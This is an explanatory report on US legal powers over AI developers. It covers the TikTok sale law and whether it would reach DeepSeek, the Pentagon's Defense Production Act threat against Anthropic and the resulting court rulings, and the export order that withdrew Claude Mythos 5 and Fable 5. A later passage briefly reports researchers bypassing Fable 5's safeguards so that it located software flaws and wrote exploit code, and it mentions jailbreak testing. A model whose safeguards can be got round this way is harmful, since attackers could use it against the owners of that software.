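The law penalizes app stores and hosting companies but not users. Nobody in the United States may distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" through an app store, or host it for American users, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*. A store or host that breaks this rule faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for every American who used the app as a result. With TikTok's 170 million American users, the maximum would be $850 billion.

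The law names ByteDance and TikTok and covers any app or website that they or their subsidiaries operate, regardless of size. It applies to another company only if a foreign adversary controls that company and the president determines that it presents a significant threat to national security. Companies controlled by a foreign adversary include those with headquarters in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and those at least 20% owned by people or firms from those countries. The company must also be a "covered company", meaning that it runs an app or website with more than a million monthly users, where people with accounts can share content with one another. Apps mainly for product or travel reviews are exempt.

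The owner then has 270 days to sell. The president must find that the sale ends the adversary's control and rules out any continuing "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The president can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale is well advanced and binding agreements are in place.

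### The Supreme Court's reasoning

President Trump tried to restrict TikTok by executive order in 2020, but federal courts blocked the restrictions because they went beyond his emergency economic powers. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld Congress's law as it applied to TikTok, without dissent, two days before the ban was due to start.

The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law had to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech. It found that the law targeted Chinese control of TikTok rather than what people said on it, and that the government could justify the law by the need to keep Americans' personal data from China. The law therefore faced only "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden substantially no more speech than necessary.

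TikTok could collect the names, photographs and job titles in a user's contact list, and Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand over that data. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand it because it had better ways to get the information. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction and thought the remedy proportionate, because TikTok could keep operating under a new owner.

The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The Court did not rule on this argument, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law just to protect Americans' data. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was glad that the Court had not endorsed this argument, because what one person considers covert manipulation another considers "editorial discretion".

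A law that targeted a Chinese chatbot for its answers about Taiwan would be much harder to defend than one that targeted it for where it stores users' questions. Even the data argument might not apply to a chatbot, because the Court relied on TikTok's scale and said that a law against any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

### The delays and the sale

TikTok went offline in January 2025 and returned almost immediately, as Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) describes. The law allows only one extension, which would have expired no later than April 2025, but Trump postponed enforcement repeatedly. His last postponement, a 120-day pause ordered in September 2025, moved the deadline to 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. The law also makes binding agreements a condition of any extension, but Fortune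 (2025) reported that ByteDance and TikTok signed them with the main investors only in December 2025.

The sale closed on 22 January 2026. According to Schulze's *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026), Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15% of a new American joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance's stake is just below the 20% at which the law would presume Chinese control. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) put the value at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think TikTok earns from American advertising in a year.

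The joint venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, with Oracle checking compliance. This seems hard to reconcile with the law, which rules out "any cooperation" on the algorithm. The best defence is probably that ByteDance supplies the software but no longer helps to operate it. The law lets the president decide whether the arrangement complies, so a president who wants a deal has wide discretion to approve one. A chatbot sold on similar terms could keep running on its former owner's model.

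### Would the law cover DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's chatbot sends Americans' questions to servers in China, which is close to the danger that persuaded the Court. The definition is the difficulty.

| What the law requires | DeepSeek's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Control by a foreign adversary | Yes. The company has its headquarters in Hangzhou. |
| More than one million monthly users in at least two of the previous three months | Almost certainly. The text does not say that they must be American. |
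| Accounts with which people can generate, share and view content | Partly. People have accounts and generate text, but sharing is doubtful. |
| Users can generate or distribute content that other users can view | Not through an ordinary private chat. |
| Users can view content that other users generated | Not through an ordinary private chat. |
| Main purpose is not reviews | Yes. |
| A presidential determination, after public notice and a report to Congress | The president would have to make one. |

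In an ordinary chat, one user types a question, the model answers, and no other user sees either. Someone could argue that the model passes content between users because it learned from their conversations, but that is a very strained reading of "content generated by other users."

The analysis would change if a chatbot let users publish conversations at links that other users could open. A user's questions would then be content that others can view, and the law requires only that "1 or more users" be able to do this. The government could argue that the link is enough. DeepSeek would reply that Congress was plainly describing social media, and that a minor button doesn't turn a chatbot into a social network. The government has the stronger argument on the text alone, but DeepSeek could remove the button before the president acted.

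Congress named ByteDance in the law, so the law would cover its Doubao chatbot if it opened to Americans, even if users could not share anything on it.

If the president designated DeepSeek, American app stores would have to drop the app. The website could stay reachable, since the company hosts it in China and the law's ban on hosting applies only within the United States. An American firm that runs the published weights on its own servers operates its own application and would have little reason to buy DeepSeek's American business.

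### Orders and bills against foreign chatbots

American officials have mostly restricted the government's own use of DeepSeek. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking it on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it the next month.

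The widest order came from the Department of Homeland Security. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, and the department published it in October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove existing ones unless they obtain an exception. The order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models, so it can apply to American-run copies of the weights that the TikTok law would probably not cover. It excludes national security systems, which other authorities govern. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

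Several bills would go further:

- The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 would have a federal council list AI systems from adversary countries and bar agencies from most use of them, according to FedScoop's *Congress seeks ban on government use of foreign adversary AI*.
- The App ID Act, reintroduced in January 2026, would make apps disclose adversary ownership or data storage, Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Push App Disclosure Rules Tied to Foreign Adversaries* (2026) reports.
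- The Blocking CCP Spy Tech Act of May 2026 would give officials a year to investigate DeepSeek and five other Hangzhou companies. They could then join a federal list of communications equipment and services that threaten security, according to IANS's *US bill targets Chinese tech firms over national security concerns* (2026).

None of these would force a sale. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They did not recommend a general ban on private use. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, thinks an outright ban on freely available Chinese models could conflict with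 the First Amendment.

### Could an American developer be forced to sell?

The government could not use the TikTok law to force a sale of OpenAI or Anthropic unless investors from an adversary country acquired at least a fifth of the company or otherwise gained control of it. Other laws could force a sale, but only at a high price or after a long lawsuit.

A court can order a company to sell a business under antitrust law, but only after finding a violation, such as an illegal monopoly or a merger that substantially reduces competition. Having the most popular chatbot is not a violation. Judges are reluctant to break companies up. In 2001 an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had found that it illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

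A chatbot would be awkward to sell separately, because the public app and the API can run on the same model. The buyer would need a licence to the model or a copy of its weights. If the buyer got a copy, two companies could sell that model to the Pentagon instead of one.

The Fifth Amendment also allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, but the president cannot do this without authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman for this reason after he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The priority power in the Defense Production Act doesn't provide that authorisation, since it covers a company's products and not ownership of the company. Congress could authorise the purchase of a chatbot business, but it would be extremely expensive. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*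 (Ziady, 2026) reports that even 5% of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

### Proposals for government shares

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). According to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*, the discussions behind this were about companies giving up shares voluntarily, and Anthropic was not taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted the idea. In a version Ziady describes, citing the Financial Times, the leading developers would each put 5% of their shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. People familiar with the talks said this might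 need an act of Congress.

These were still proposals in the autumn, when Trump was asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The government already buys shares by agreement, but this does not establish a power to take them from an unwilling company. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank whose analyst Tad DeHaven says the administration acted without congressional approval. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, including rights to acquire shares later, and reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deal structures untested.

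However, requiring a company's consent can offer it little protection. In August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% in return for up to $8.9 billion, days after Trump called for its chief executive to resign. AI developers that need federal contracts and permission to release their models could face similar pressure.

The effect of a government stake on a halt would depend on the rights attached to it. The government's Intel shares came with no board seat, so they give it little say over products. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions, and a similar share in an AI developer could let officials block the closure of a service they use. A government that profits from a chatbot would also have less reason to shut it down.

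### ByteDance's research in China

The TikTok sale changed who runs an American video service. It did not require ByteDance to stop training models, delete weights or give up chips in China, and the law gives the government no power to order any of this. ByteDance kept ownership of the recommendation algorithm, which it develops in China.

ByteDance has continued its AI work. In February 2026, the month after the sale, it released Seedance 2.0, a video-generation model, and Doubao 2.0, a new generation of the models behind its chatbot.

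The sale may have left ByteDance with less money for research, because the company gave up most of its ownership of the American joint venture. ByteDance also lost some control over American users' data, which it had used to train TikTok's recommendations. That loss matters less for its chatbot Doubao than for TikTok, because Doubao is built mainly for users in China.

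## The Pentagon's attempt to make Anthropic sell on its terms

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American developer Anthropic to let the military use its model Claude for "all lawful uses." He said that if the company refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government excluded it. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the exclusion, but no court has ruled on whether the government could have forced Anthropic to sell.

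### Anthropic's two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed.

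Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. Anthropic relied on the contract alone to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop prohibited uses.

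In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts.

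Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use in weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, the Associated Press reported. It objected to a supplier having any say beyond what the law requires. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would need to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be a serious drawback in a military emergency. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

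If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the exceptions would barely have restricted it in clear cases. The harder problem was who would decide the unclear ones, such as whether a particular search of Americans' data amounted to mass surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. That day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated the threat of exclusion but did not mention the Defense Production Act. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently abandoned the idea of using the Act by the 27th.

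### How an order under the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, after the Korean War raised fears of shortages. Presidents have since used it for natural disasters, California's energy crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic as well as for defence. Its main powers of compulsion, in Title I, let the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, require a capable company to accept those orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities.

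Regulations called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System turn the priority power into a routine procedure:

1. An authorised agency places a "rated order", which carries a priority rating and a delivery date. There are two ratings, DO and the more urgent DX.
2. The company must accept the order unless it has a ground for refusal. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. It may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order.
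3. The company rearranges its work so that it can deliver on time. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated ones.
4. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers. An AI developer could, for example, place a rated order with a cloud company for the computing power it needs.

Section 700.13 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the grounds on which a company may refuse an order. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for something it does not supply. It may also refuse if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years, or if accepting would break another law. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, so a company cannot rely on the first two grounds if the government is determined to have the product.

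Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but prison would seriously threaten its executives. The Act also protects a company from damages when obeying an order makes it break another contract, so a developer could delay its other customers without much fear of being sued.

Title I is temporary, and Congress has extended it many times. When Hegseth made his threat, it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The government could issue an order after that date only if Congress extended Title I again.

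### How a rated order could displace the public

Suppose a developer has enough computing power to serve 100 units of use at once. The public uses 90, and 10 are idle. The government then places a rated order for 30.

The developer first uses the 10 idle units. It takes the other 20 from the public, whose use falls from 90 to 70, a drop of about 22%.

| Situation | Government use | Public use | Idle |
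|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| After a rated order for 30 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| The same order, with the public chatbot closed | 30 | 0 | 70 |

An order for 10 units or fewer would not displace anyone, and the developer could restore public use by renting more chips. The arithmetic would be the same if a cloud company ran the model for the government on chips it also rented to other customers.

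Here the public service shrinks because state AI work grows. The last row shows why closing the chatbot would not protect a developer from such an order. Closing it would make all 100 units available, and the government's request requires only 30.

Withdrawing the model from all customers would give the developer a better argument, because it could say it no longer supplies the product. Even then, the regulations require a company that has sold an item in the past two years to accept rated orders for it, up to the amount sold in that period. A developer that withdrew its model last month and kept it for internal research would probably still have to supply it.

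### Could the Act have forced Anthropic's hand?

Whether the Defense Production Act could compel Anthropic depends on what the government demanded. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between demands for priority access to an existing product, changes to its contract terms, and retraining.

The government is in its strongest position if it wants the existing model on existing terms. It regularly uses priority orders for software and computing services. Anthropic could hardly deny that it supplied Claude, and it was willing to keep doing so with the two exceptions. This part of the law was not in dispute.

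Removing the exceptions from the contract is a harder case. The government could argue that Claude would be the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, under different contract terms. Anthropic could reply that its usage limits are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them.

Anthropic's position looks good under the ordinary rules for rated orders. The two limits had always been in its military terms, so they were regularly established, which gives it a ground for refusal. Those terms were also already more permissive than its commercial ones. But the Commerce Department could override that ground. The government could also use the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government, though he agrees with Charlie Bullock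 of the Institute for Law & AI that neither side has a "slam dunk".

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the government had barely used the Act's allocation power since the Korean War. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator told the Associated Press that no government had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it provide a product it considered unsafe.

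Removing the contract terms also would not have changed Claude's training. If Claude still refused certain requests, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to train a different version.

That demand would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said the government can use the Act to make companies accept orders for things they don't normally make. Baker disagrees, because Congress did not clearly grant that power. The Supreme Court's "major questions doctrine" supports him, since it makes judges sceptical when the government claims vast powers from unclear wording.

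The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a "critical technology item", and describe retraining in those terms. Anthropic could respond that choosing how a model behaves is a form of editorial judgment, so an order to remove the model's safeguards would violate the company's free speech by making it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some decisions about what an algorithm displays, but it has not decided whether that protection covers training a language model.

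Rozenshtein compares the problem to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not given the government that authority. The comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because the FBI relied on a general law that lets courts issue orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly authorises the government to compel companies.

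The government could use the Act's priority power to order Anthropic to do the retraining, but not to stop its researchers from resigning, because that power does not cover employment contracts.

The Pentagon did not need any of these powers to keep running the copies of Claude it already had, because Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after delivering it to a national security system. Forcing Anthropic to sell would have mattered more for getting future models, continued support and legal permission to use Claude as the Pentagon wished.

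### The government chooses exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. Hegseth then ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

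The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, told teams using Anthropic's AI to pause work it funded. The government's own order disrupted its AI work within days, whereas Anthropic's refusal to change its terms had left existing systems running.

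Much of this was temporary. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 3 April the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many agencies, announced it was restoring Anthropic's products, according to Mondaq.

Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon on 4 March. Each designated the company under a different statute, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

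| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress passed after a 2010 Senate report on threats to Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Any of various acts, including sabotage and otherwise manipulating a product's design |
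| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | The court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September |

Both designations were narrower than Hegseth's public announcement. The government conceded in Lin's court that section 3252 did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under that designation, they could also use an ordinary Claude licence to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon could forbid this by other means.

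### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, largely because the department had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for about two years and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

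The four-page memorandum containing the Pentagon's whole rationale also hurt its case. Michael dated it 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the sanctions. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access went unchallenged. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new Claude model before they approve it. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but the Pentagon decides whether to install one. Lin ruled that officials had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no notice or chance to correct the mistake beforehand.

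On the statute, Lin read "adversary" and the list of hostile acts as covering covert sabotage, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. She also found procedural failures:

- Hegseth did not explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered.
- The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

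Lin treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as further evidence of a pretext, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since a government could want to compel supply of a valuable product because it doesn't trust the supplier to keep providing it. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a security risk, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

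Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. MeriTalk reports that, according to Michael, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers by June.

### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

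When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the section 4713 designation, it described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin instead focused on the company's public criticism. The appeals court also gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

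Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in September. Their majority opinion relied on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it trains restrictions into Claude, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In their view, Hegseth could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design the model not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract.

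The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that section 4713 concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. The ruling could matter to other companies, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under this reading, a safeguard could contribute to a supply-chain designation even if the developer disclosed it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

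### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings concern separate designations, and the difference between "an adversary" and "any person" largely explains the results. Lin required some reason to suspect hostile sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit needed only a reasonable fear that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the wider campaign against Anthropic was retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in a designation made on the same day in the same dispute. But the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from courts in California, so its decision did not overturn hers.

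Because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation, it can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from Trump's government-wide order and from Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

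### The question no court has answered

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from Anthropic. They disagree about how far it may go in labelling and excluding the company. Neither decided whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a developer to supply its model, give up its contract terms or train a new version.

A court test would require an actual order. Rozenshtein and Bullock expect a developer to obey under protest, since disobedience could be a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. A judge might rule within days, but the government could have the model by then. If the developer had to hand over weights to run on an isolated network, winning the lawsuit later would not by itself remove them from that network.

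A president may prefer to keep the law uncertain because, as Baker points out, the mere possibility that he will use a power can make a company negotiate. Hegseth's threat did not have that effect on Anthropic, but a smaller developer with fewer other customers might have given in.

Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Title I expires unless Congress extends it, so using it to seize control of a developer's terms could put its other defence uses at risk.

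## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: withheld from the public, then withdrawn by order

Two restrictions in 2026 limited access to Anthropic's strongest models. In April the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it only to selected organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. The NSA could use Mythos Preview when the public could not, but parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the June order.

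### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose programming skill also makes it very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that the model has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to a program's makers. Attackers could use these discoveries to break into systems, so Anthropic withheld the model from general release and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start on repairs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls the decision to withhold it unusual.

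The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Participants didn't need the weights because they used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud company's service, which also meant that Anthropic could cut them off.

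Two sources told Axios in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and one said the model was used more widely within the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. Axios could not establish how the agency used the model, but most other Glasswing participants were searching their own systems for weaknesses. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. That would go beyond Glasswing's defensive purpose, although Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations.

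The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos in April, Axios reported. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but it was unclear whether turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get the model. The White House was negotiating wider federal access even as the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic as a supplier, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

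Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public did not hold back the NSA. It may have given the agency a temporary advantage, because hackers and foreign intelligence services could not buy the same tool. CISA's position probably depended more on who had negotiated a place in the programme than on the lack of a public release.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against misuse. It also released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department.

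Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials were reportedly also concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). Engadget gives no details,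 but such a breach would be more serious than the Amazon finding because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the demonstration code. Anthropic also said no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. These are the company's own tests, and it had a strong commercial interest in the results.

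Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a law with a transparent and fair process. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a frontier model, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses.

Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Foreign employees of American firms could also use the models through their employers' software without dealing with Anthropic directly. The company would have had to check the citizenship of everyone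 using a model that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Instead, it closed both models to everyone and kept its other models available.

### How a chat could count as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department sends these letters under its Export Administration Regulations to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

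If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, export rules can treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". On the department's apparent theory, Anthropic exports Fable 5 to India when an Indian engineer on a work visa in California asks the model to check some code. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as stretching laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model.

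Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the theory that access to the model counts as an export. The engineer receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government could reply that access to a model allows distillation, which Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of practising. But the rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat an export when the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code one. The department's theory is stronger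 for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, since they handle the technology itself.

The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the order poorly. Section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations concerns military-intelligence use by parties from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The order covered all foreign nationals, so a British security tester needed the same permission as a Chinese intelligence officer. Lutnick also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

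In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a bipartisan group of four House members asked him whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that this law requires. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably makes a ruling on its theory less likely.

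Other legal routes also have gaps. Rozenshtein, whose analysis of the Defense Production Act informed the debate over Anthropic's contract, has suggested that individual answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers. The Commerce Department could have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created an entry for model weights. Treasury sanctions cover some cloud services, but Congress barred their use against "informational materials", which arguably include both Fable and its answers.

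### The executive order on model testing

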